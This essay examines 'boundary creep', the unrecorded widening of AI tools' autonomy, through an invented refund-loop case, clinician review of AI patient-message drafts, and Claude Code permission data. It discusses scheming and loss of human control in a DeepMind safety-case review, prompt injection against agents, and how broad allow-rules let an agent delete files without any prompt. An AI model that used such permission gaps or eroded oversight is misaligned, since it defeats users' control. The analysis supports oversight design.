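# Boundary creep: how AI tools move from drafting to acting without a formal decision

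## What boundary creep is and why it can happen without a decision

Boundary creep is the gradual widening of what an AI tool does without human review, with no recorded decision to widen it. It often starts with a drafting assistant, whose output has no effect until a person sends, merges or signs it. It can end with an agent, an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. Few organisations publish how their staff stopped checking, so an invented case can show the steps more completely than a real one.

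### A support team and its refunds

For example, an online shop for kitchen equipment might have nine people who answer customers' emails. In January the head of support buys a tool that drafts replies. A representative reads each draft, corrects it and sends it. The whole team knows about the change. A purchase order records it, and a new line in the team handbook requires a person to read every reply before it goes out.

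By April the drafts are good, and representatives check only the customer's name before pressing send. The tool hasn't changed since January. Each representative knows their own habit and probably guesses at their colleagues'. The head of support sees only that the queue clears faster, and is pleased. Nobody records the change, and the ticket system still files each reply under the name of whoever pressed send.

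In June, two people are on holiday and the queue doubles. A shift supervisor finds an auto-send option, which sends the tool's messages without anyone reading them first, and switches it on for tickets the tool labels "routine". The change seems small because nobody was reading those replies anyway. The shift notices because a third of the queue has gone. The only written record is one cheerful message in the team chat and an entry in the tool's settings history. Nobody has defined "routine", and the tool's own classifier sorts the tickets. The option stays on after the two people return.

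In September the supervisor gets tired of manually issuing the refunds promised in routine replies. An engineer connects the tool to the payment system through the supervisor's account, which can refund up to £150 at a time. The tool now reads a ticket, issues the refund, reads the payment system's response, writes to the customer and takes the next ticket. This is an autonomous loop, in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again without a person between the steps. The engineer and the supervisor know about it. Finance sees more refunds under the supervisor's name and attributes them to a busy autumn. The only paperwork is a work item called "connect refunds", which the engineer closed the same afternoon.

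Nobody formally decided that software may pay out the shop's money. The head of support approved a drafting tool, the supervisor decided to flip a switch to get through a bad week, and the engineer joined two systems because a colleague asked. A formal decision is a recorded choice by a named person with authority, which states what the tool may do, on what evidence, and when someone will review the choice. The chat message has a name and a date but little else that a formal decision requires.

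Boundary creep, by this definition, does not necessarily have a bad result. Auto-send may well be the right way to answer questions about delivery dates, and a head of support might have chosen it after looking at the error rate, but nobody looked at it.

### Rival names

"Boundary creep" is not a standard term. On an undated sales page, the vendor Agentius uses "authority creep" for nearly the same progression as the shop's, from drafting messages to sending them and then to approving routine refunds. The Decision Lab's *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?* uses "delegation creep" and focuses on the kind of task, which moves from sorting email towards screening job candidates or triaging welfare cases. NHIMG's security-industry glossary uses "action authority drift", and notes that definitions vary between vendors and that some teams call the problem "permission creep". "Function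 creep" is an older and broader term for any system or store of data that ends up serving a purpose other than the one that justified it, with or without AI.

These names overlap with boundary creep but don't match it exactly. A company that openly votes to let its drafting tool screen job candidates has given the tool a weightier task, but the boundary has not crept, because the company recorded a decision. The shop's April habit is boundary creep, but it involves no new task or permission, so someone who looks only for new uses or wider access would miss it. The Decision Lab does allow for this kind of case, and cites a 2026 framework by Ibitoye and colleagues that uses "decision substitution" for an end state in which people remain formally involved but their judgement now has little influence.

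### Settings, permissions and attention

In the shop, attention changed in April, a setting in June and a permission in September. Discussions of AI autonomy often treat these as the same thing. A setting determines whether the tool's output must go through a person before it takes effect, attention is what that person actually does with the output, and a permission determines what the tool can access.

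Researchers have drawn parts of this distinction under other names. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, separates authority (the decisions an agent may make) from autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) contrasts autonomy with agency, the capacity to act, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

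Each kind of change increases the effect of the other. When the supervisor switched on auto-send, the worst likely outcome was an embarrassing email. The payment connection made that earlier choice riskier, but nobody reconsidered it. The connection would have been much less alarming if a person had still been pressing send. Each step looked modest compared with the one before it, which is largely why no one felt that a decision was due.

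Attention is harder to track because it declines while the formal arrangement stays the same. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can therefore gain real authority while managers keep the sign-off. The argument is theoretical and concerns managers, but it describes April well. The representative can still refuse any draft, but in practice the tool determines what the customer hears. The law has its own tests for whether such a sign-off counts as human involvement.

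Reviewing an agent only when its software changes can miss boundary creep. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the ways an agent may change, including a new model, prompt, tool or memory, and adds that its authority may become inappropriate even if the agent does not change. One-click sending, for example, was reasonable as long as somebody read the draft. A review triggered by software changes would catch the payment connection and, if thorough, auto-send, but it would miss what happened in April, when the software stayed the same.

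### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sort agents by the role left to the user:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, can edit what it produces and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
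- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The line between consultant and approver is the least obvious. An agent writing a report may ask a consultant what the report should contain, but with an approver, it picks a format itself and asks for confirmation.

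The roles have spread beyond the original essay. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort companies' in-house agents by risk. In the shop, the roles differ depending on whether we go by the design or by what people do.

| Month | What changed | Role by design | Role in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A new drafting tool | Operator | Operator |
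| April | Attention | Operator | Approver who does not read |
| June | A setting | Observer for routine tickets, operator for the rest | Observer for routine tickets, approver who does not read for the rest |
| September | A permission | Observer of replies and payments on routine tickets | Observer who does not look at the log |

The placing is rough, since the same representative holds different roles for different tickets. Still, it shows that the team never passes through the collaborator or consultant roles, in which a person and an agent exchange the most information about the work. Drift can therefore skip levels.

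The gap between the last two columns is a problem for the framework. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and they argue that developers can choose the level deliberately, whatever the agent's capability. The recommendation is sound, but it doesn't describe what happened at the shop in April, when the level changed in practice and no developer touched the design. They recognize the danger and list how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open questions. They also propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy level and need renewal whenever its tools or surroundings change. The shop would have had to renew its certificate when it added the payment connection, but not when drafts went unread.

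*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the more useful measure for studying creep. Wang and colleagues graded 695 incidents from two public databases as low or high autonomy, according to the role people actually held at the moment of failure. The high-autonomy group includes cases in which supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected, so the imagined April case has real counterparts. The data can't show how common they are, because the incident reports rarely described approval requirements consistently enough for finer grading, and a database of failures leaves out teams that stopped reading but had no failure. Wang and colleagues also describe the amount of work an agent does between points of human involvement as fixed at deployment. That may be true of the configuration, but how much people actually read can change afterward.

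### Why careful people stop checking

Nobody in the shop is reckless, and research on automation gives reasons to expect much the same from conscientious staff.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. It leads people to miss problems the system did not flag and to follow recommendations that are wrong. A representative who reads a fluent draft promising a refund within fourteen days is more likely to check whether it reads well than whether fourteen days is the shop's policy. The representative's confidence in the draft is a poor check on its accuracy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a controlled study by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

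Complacency concerns how closely people watch a system rather than whether they believe it. People who monitor a system that is nearly always right gradually stop monitoring it, especially when they have other work to do. According to Ghanem, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey found this effect in experts as well as novices, and found that training and instruction do little to prevent it. People became vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that a stern reminder about the handbook would achieve little at the shop, and that people would read the drafts less carefully as the drafts improved.

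Lisanne Bainbridge described a related irony of automation in the 1980s. As a machine becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, but the cases they take over are harder and they have had less practice. Someone who joined the support team in July has never worked out a disputed refund from scratch, and the first one they get will be one the tool could not handle.

Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how a departure from a rule becomes accepted practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. The usual example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which many people blame partly on this process. It happens to a group, unlike bias and complacency, which happen to a person. In April, skipping the draft broke a handbook rule that everyone knew, but by June people were using the fact that drafts were already being skipped as the argument for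 auto-send.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. According to Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Rehberger worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. A refund loop that takes its input from strangers' emails is an obvious target, and nobody can tell from months of honest customers how it would respond to a dishonest one.

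Even without an attacker, a clean record is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a serious error. A representative who sends 500 drafts unread has about a 61 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 500) of sending no bad ones, and would then reasonably feel that the drafts are fine. If auto-send is then turned on for a hundred tickets a day, the same error rate produces a serious mistake every ten days on average. These figures are invented, but the general problem is that people come to trust a tool on a small sample and then run it on a large one. Rehberger's essay argues from what he has observed in the industry and has no data on how often organisations reason this way, though the arithmetic helps explain why they would.

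Ghanem describes a progression in which a person first approves each action, then monitors a stream of actions, then receives a summary afterwards. Ghanem names speed as a cause, in addition to psychology. When a machine finishes in seconds, an approval step becomes a bottleneck, so somebody will remove it. The supervisor in June had not grown complacent, but had a queue to clear while two people were away.

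### A forecast of the same drift inside an AI company

The fullest published description of boundary creep is in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers also looked for routes to harm that need no scheming, one of which is organisational drift.

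Boundary creep begins with low-risk uses such as code review, unit tests and documentation. As the model builds up a history of good work, teams give it more autonomy and hand over tasks that senior engineers used to do, at first with oversight and then with progressively less. In the end the model writes most of the new software, or runs large parts of the research that produces its successors. Along the way, people come to understand the system less. This matters most to Barrett and colleagues, because to control a system people must know what state it is in and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. They can lose both abilities even if the model behaves perfectly well. The pathway strictly requires only that the model can act on its own.

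This is a reasoned prediction, not a measurement. The six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months, had little contact with DeepMind, and developed their pathways through group brainstorming. They did not observe any team at Google drifting. They also set out to show that the system was not safe, which is good practice in reviewing a safety case but doesn't reveal how often the weaknesses it finds occur. They call the scenario "highly plausible" where robust oversight is absent, because drift of this kind is well documented even in industries with decades of experience of dangerous systems. That is a fair reason to expect it, though an AI developer has unusually strong motives to watch its own models. Only records from inside such a company could show whether those motives outlast a long run of good work.

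## Replies to patients: drafts that doctors send unread or unedited

Hospitals can partly measure how oversight weakens, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to predict it. When a doctor answers a patient through an online portal, the records system can keep the patient's question, the AI draft, the reply sent and the time between each step. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI in their clinicians' inboxes, according to *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* in Medical Economics.

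### From the patient's question to the send button

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe the workflow at a large academic hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, which uses records software from the American company Epic:

1. A patient writes a message in the portal, and the system files it as general, results, medications or paperwork.
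2. The system combines a standard prompt for that category with the message and parts of the patient's chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments.
3. A language model (GPT-4 at the time) writes a draft reply.
4. The clinician sees the message and the draft, and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank page.
5. The clinician edits the text, or leaves it alone, and presses send.

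The software doesn't let anyone send a draft straight from the fourth step. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe this as a safety measure, and the hospital requires clinicians to review each message before sending it. But the software can only force clinicians to open the draft as a reply, not to read it.

### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch mistakes in such drafts, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and asked them to edit and "send" the drafts. Four drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening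 complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

Only one of 20 doctors fixed all four faulty AI-drafted replies to patients, and the average doctor missed 66.6 per cent of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. At least 13 of the doctors missed each error. Medical Economics reports that between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited.

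If at least 65 per cent of the doctors missed an error and at most 45 per cent sent the draft untouched, then at least a fifth changed something in the draft and left the error in. Perhaps they softened the greeting or cut a sentence. An edit therefore doesn't prove that a doctor checked the medical content.

After the exercise, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible and fits older research on automation bias. But all 20 doctors worked from drafts, so we can't tell from the simulation how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing from scratch. They may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for an answer, or more careful because they knew researchers would look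 at their replies. The two-thirds figure is also rough, since it comes from four errors and 20 doctors, and other errors might well have given a different one.

### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In real clinics, doctors and nurses leave most drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), by Soumik Mandal and colleagues at New York University, followed 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. When these professionals saw a draft, they started their reply from it in 19.4 per cent of cases. The rate rose from 12 to 20 per cent as the health system improved its prompts.

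Clinicians in Groningen chose the draft for 58 per cent of 919 replies, a much higher share, but in more than half of those cases they kept less than a tenth of its text. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, drew substantially on the draft. Earlier pilots had found adoption of around 20 per cent, so the newer studies don't suggest that clinicians have rapidly turned to AI to write their replies.

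The time savings are small or absent. In Groningen, the median reply took 153 seconds when the clinician kept a good part of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a somewhat larger difference in New York, with medians of 331 and 355 seconds. But that system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80 per cent that never received a reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* describes a more recent study at Columbia University's medical centre, which linked use of the tool to a 29.5 per cent faster turnaround. But overall response times rose by 8.6 per cent after the tool was introduced. Clinicians choose which drafts to use and may pick those that answer easy questions, so the tool did not necessarily cause the faster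 turnaround.

These results suggest that doctors in general do not send drafts without checking them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it. The simulation's results are much less reassuring, but it gave each doctor a series of drafts to handle in one sitting, whereas a doctor at work can ignore the tool.

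### Good drafts or weak review?

Some of the drafts that doctors send unedited are also unread, meaning that nobody took in their content before they went out. But a doctor can also read a draft carefully, find nothing wrong and send it as it is, which is how a drafting assistant should work. A low rate of editing may therefore mean only that the drafts are good.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) offers the best support for this reply. Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit an AI draft directly, and a third could tell the model how to change its draft. The doctors who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6 per cent). Colleagues who didn't know how each answer was produced rated the draft-based answers as more accurate, more complete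 and less harmful than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, against 7 of the directly edited ones. The answers written from scratch were very short, averaging about 90 characters against 335, which probably lowered their ratings for completeness. Even so, drafts that doctors mostly left alone would apparently have served patients better than answers the doctors wrote themselves.

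The times in the study suggest that the doctors also read the drafts. In the direct-editing condition, they spent an average of 27.9 seconds on each answer overall and 50.2 seconds on each one they changed, which implies about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. The drafts were about sixty words long, which most adults can read in about fifteen seconds.

Doctors who read a draft did not always correct it, however. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The doctor who reviewed it would have said two weeks, but left the draft unedited because the advice was "not completely wrong". The patient would have received the model's advice under the doctor's name. Another doctor in the group said that the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking".

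A hospital that wanted to know whether its own clinicians were reading could collect several kinds of data.

**Planted errors** would be the most direct test. The hospital would insert known mistakes into a small number of live drafts, and the software would hold back any reply that still contained one when the clinician pressed send. This would distinguish mistakes that clinicians missed from drafts they left unedited because they were good.

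**Reading time** is easier to collect because the audit logs already record it. In Groningen, clinicians who used a good part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between last opening the message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. The extra 19 seconds is about enough to read a draft of some fifty words, so the typical clinician there probably did read it. But a quarter of those who used the draft started their reply within 32 seconds, which also had to cover reading the patient's message. Some of them may have read the draft after opening the reply. An open window also doesn't prove that the clinician was reading. In a passage quoted in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, the New York researchers acknowledged that they could not determine with certainty whether clinicians read the drafts they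 didn't use.

**Edits by message type** would show whether clinicians edit where the risk is. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients were associated with* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues that breaks edits down this way. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A clinician who often corrects appointment times and never changes the clinical advice is probably checking what is easy to check, though the model may simply be better at medicine than at scheduling. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) found that clinicians differ a good deal in what they would change, so it is more useful to compare a clinician's edits with their own from a few months earlier than with a colleague's.

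The number of changed words is a poor substitute for all of these. Changing "one week" to "two weeks" barely alters the text, but it reverses the advice for a patient on day ten. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, make a similar criticism of the standard text-similarity scores, which the Groningen study used. They collected 146,681 patient messages from Stanford's health system, each with its AI draft and final reply, and built an automated checker to find errors in the drafts. Running such a checker on the final replies too could be a better test, because it would show how many of the errors survived review. However, the checker's error labels fully matched a physician's in only half of the 100 cases they compared.

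### How many wrong replies go out

A rough estimate of the number of wrong replies a clinician sends is the number of drafts they use, multiplied by the share that contain an error, multiplied by the share of errors missed in the simulation.

Suppose a clinician receives 20 drafts a day, which is at the high end for an inbox, and works 20 days a month, for a total of 400 drafts a month. The miss rate is 66.6 per cent. The error rate is the hardest figure to choose. The Stanford checker flagged between 307 and 350 of 1,570 drafts, depending on its configuration, or about one in five. A physician flagged 57 out of 100, but the researchers had chosen about half of those 100 because the checker had already flagged them. Both counts include harmless faults of tone and workflow. The share of drafts with an error that could harm a patient is probably much lower, so the table uses three different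 rates.

| Share of drafts with an error | Wrong replies a month if the clinician uses one draft in five | Wrong replies a month if the clinician uses every draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 per cent | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| 20 per cent | 10.7 | 53.3 |

If clinicians used the drafts about as little as those in New York, and 5 per cent of the drafts were wrong, each clinician would send two or three wrong replies a month. One person could easily overlook that many, but a clinic with fifty clinicians would send about 133 a month.

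The estimate could be too high, because clinicians presumably discard the worst drafts. It could also be too low. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation contained an error, and people tend to watch less closely when errors are rarer, so clinicians could miss more than two thirds of errors if only 1 per cent of drafts contain one.

If drafts become accurate enough, fewer wrong replies can reach patients even when clinicians stop reading them. If the error rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent and the clinician stopped reading the 80 drafts they use each month, they would send 0.8 wrong replies a month, down from 2.7 when they still read them. A hospital that knew its own error rate could therefore make a reasonable case for dropping review of some kinds of message.

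### Why this counts as creep

Doctors who send drafts unread are in the same position as the shop's representatives in April. They have stopped reviewing drafts without a recorded decision, although the hospital's policy still requires review, its settings haven't changed and a doctor still presses send.

The published studies give better evidence that doctors send drafts unread or unedited than that they drifted into doing so. Biro and colleagues observed doctors in one exercise, so they could measure how many errors got through, but not whether the same doctors would have caught more of them six months earlier. In New York, use of the drafts rose from 12 to 20 per cent after the prompts improved, which doesn't imply that doctors read them less. None of these studies tracked the same clinicians' attention over months. It is reasonable to infer from research on automation in other fields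 that attention declines over time, but this hasn't been measured for patient messages.

### What California counts as review

AB 3030, a 2024 California law, requires clinics, doctors' offices and health facilities to label AI-generated messages that contain clinical information about a patient and to explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" (California Health and Safety Code § 1339.75), so sending an unlabeled draft unread can be unlawful. The legislature added this exemption by amendment, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). Morgan Lewis notes in *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024) that the review must happen before the message is sent, and that the law doesn't cover messages about scheduling or billing.

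The exception sets no minimum reading time and doesn't require a record that the doctor read the draft. On a plain reading, a glance shouldn't count, because the law requires the doctor to both read and review the draft, and someone who checks only the patient's name has arguably done neither. A doctor who reads the whole draft and misses the ketoacidosis is a harder case, but has probably met the requirement, because the exception requires a review and doesn't require that the review catch every error. No court ruling or guidance from the Medical Board appears to settle how much attention is enough.

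This makes the law awkward to apply to boundary creep. Suppose a clinic leaves the label off because its doctors review every draft. If a doctor stops reading the drafts, the law requires the label on their clinical messages, but the portal keeps sending them without it, and neither the clinic nor the patient can tell. The Medical Board has jurisdiction over physicians who break the rule, but it would need evidence of whether a doctor read a draft before sending it. A clinic could avoid the problem by labelling every message that began as an AI draft.

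It also matters who reads the drafts. The New York researchers observed that drafts let support staff handle more of the messages, according to TechTarget. In California, even a careful review by a staff member with no licence or certificate would not satisfy the exception.

### Replies with no clinician at all

No public report appears to describe a health system that lets AI replies to messages addressed to a doctor go out without clinician review. This is weak evidence that none does, since a clinic that had drifted into the practice would have little reason to announce it and might not know. Most organisations require review, and when researchers interviewed 40 patients at an academic medical centre, nearly all insisted on it, as TechTarget reports in *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*. The researchers advised hospitals to configure their software so that clinicians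 can't send a message they haven't reviewed. Groningen's software already comes close to this, though it can detect only whether a clinician has clicked, not whether they have read the draft.

However, health systems have launched chatbots that answer patients directly. Epic released an assistant called Emmie in August 2025 to help with tasks such as scheduling and bills. In 2026 it added Ask Emmie, which takes health questions, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*. On July 28, Community Health Network in Indianapolis announced its launch of Emmie, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Community Health Network launches Epic's Emmie in MyChart*. Hartford HealthCare launched PatientGPT with the company K Health in March, according to TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it*.

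These chatbots act more independently than a drafting assistant in a doctor's inbox, but they aren't a case of boundary creep, because the health systems chose to launch them and said so publicly. Patients who open a chatbot also have some idea of what is answering, while patients who write to their doctor expect the doctor to have read the reply.

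## How users of a coding assistant stopped reviewing its actions

The decline in review is better documented among developers who use coding agents than among doctors, because the software asks for permission many times a day and its maker can count the answers. The best-measured product is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing login test", and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on the developer's computer until it finishes, stops to ask something or is interrupted by the developer.

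Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers feel comfortable letting it run unattended. Outsiders have checked parts of this account using surveys, an experiment and settings files that developers left public.

### Approval prompts and the ways round them

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Each time, the developer could approve the action once or, in the words of Anthropic's documentation, "allow it from then on".

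Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, or roughly 40 actions. Some actions only read files and need no approval, but approval prompts for the rest can interrupt a developer all day.

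Approval prompts also make users check decisions that most of them have already delegated to the assistant. In the same sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of being faster.

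Users could reduce the number of prompts in several ways. The easiest was to choose "don't ask again", which saves an allow-rule, a setting that permits a class of actions in advance. They could also write allow-rules by hand in a settings file, or start Claude Code in bypass mode, a form of auto-approve in which actions go ahead without any prompts. The option that turns on bypass mode has the words "dangerously skip permissions" in its name.

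In its July 2025 documentation, Anthropic said bypass mode was for use "only in Docker containers without internet", which are sealed-off environments that limit the damage an agent can do. About a year later, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company doesn't say how many of those sessions ran in a container, so some of these users may have been following the original advice. It reports that 62 per cent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

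### Why permission to run Python permits nearly everything

An allow-rule typically matches the start of a command, so `Bash(python:*)` permits any command that begins with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so a Python program can delete a folder, read saved passwords, upload a file or run any other command on the machine.

Suppose a developer lets the agent run Python without approval because it keeps running the same test script, but still wants to approve every use of `rm`, the command that deletes files. The agent can then delete a folder with a one-line Python program, and no prompt will appear. It may do this simply because Python is the easiest way to clear out some old files, without trying to evade the developer.

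Approving a single command can also authorise actions the user hasn't reviewed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. It analyses 290 user reports about agents and files, and traces 80 of them partly to users who had auto-approved the agent's actions and 31 partly to prompts that told the user too little.

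Broad rules are often the software's suggestion. UpGuard (2026), a security company, explains that when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule for them. The rule has to be wide enough to cover the next command, which will differ slightly from the last, so the offer may cover any Python script or any web address. UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and counted what they allowed:

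| What the file allows without a prompt | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Deleting files with any `rm` command | 22.2 per cent |
| Running any Python program | 14.5 per cent |
| Running any JavaScript program through Node.js | 14.4 per cent |
| Starting a new shell and running any command in it | 2.6 per cent |

Only 1.1 per cent of the files contained any rule forbidding an action. Developers normally keep these files out of public projects, so the sample probably over-represents hobby projects and careless owners. The files still show what people actually allowed, which a survey can't. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 23.4 per cent of those who answered the questions about permissions said they would never let an agent delete files.

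Anthropic's figures, from June 2026, are higher. The company reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, that "5% allow any shell command outright", and that another 43 per cent have a rule like the Python one. If the last two figures are shares of all users, nearly everyone who made a rule made one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of those who made a rule, about 24 per cent of users have such a rule, which is more consistent with UpGuard's count. Anthropic also reports that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, a pace that would take it from zero to half of all users in about a year.

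Allow-rules also outlast the task that prompted them. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" is thinking about one test script, but the rule still covers every Python program months later. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, says such choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". The settings file records the rule without a reason or a review date, so this record falls well short of a formal decision.

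### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provided the first large set of figures on how people's supervision of Claude Code varies with experience. The researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions. They couldn't read the conversations themselves, so Claude classified them. In Claude Code, they could follow whole sessions and time each turn, from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

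Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full auto-approve about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the gradual increase as users steadily coming to trust the tool.

The curve has other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some people may have wanted auto-approve from the start and taken a while to turn it on, as Anthropic acknowledges. The users at the far end of the curve are also unusual. The analysis includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. They may have been keener on autonomy all along, in which case the curve partly reflects which users stayed rather than changes in their behaviour. And in the 20 per cent of new users' sessions that ran on auto-approve, nobody was approving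 individual actions even at the beginning.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. This is a fair caution, but a person can watch a turn closely and find no reason to stop it.

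Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole cause, because the rise was smooth and didn't jump when a new model came out. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the change was limited to a small group of ambitious uses. The longest turns have shortened somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

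At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better model needs fewer corrections, so the drop alone doesn't show whether staff were paying less attention.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* offers a partial check from outside Anthropic. Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering teams, used its customers' Claude Code activity data, with trends running to late April 2026. As in Anthropic's data, most uses were short and a few were very long, with a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Unlike Anthropic, Jellyfish saw the longest turns jump when a new model, Opus 4.7, arrived and then settle back, which suggests that capability matters more than Anthropic's smooth curve implied.

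Jellyfish also classed 83 per cent of the longest turns as having low supervision, meaning that a person was active for no more than 30 per cent of the time. The figure is high largely because Jellyfish ends a turn when a person steps in. Agents also spent most of some long runs waiting. One ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. The data doesn't include approvals, so it can't confirm the rise from 20 to 40 per cent.

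### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an earlier post on auto mode, it had put the figure at 93 per cent. If the company counted both the same way, refusals had fallen from 7 per cent of prompts to 3 per cent.

A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading. Like a doctor's low rate of editing, it may only mean that there was little to correct. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them.

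As evidence that users approve actions without reviewing them, Anthropic notes that when Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. This suggests that users do object when they engage with what Claude proposes, but a plan also gives them much more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or puts the steps in an awkward order, whereas few would care how the agent lists the files in a folder.

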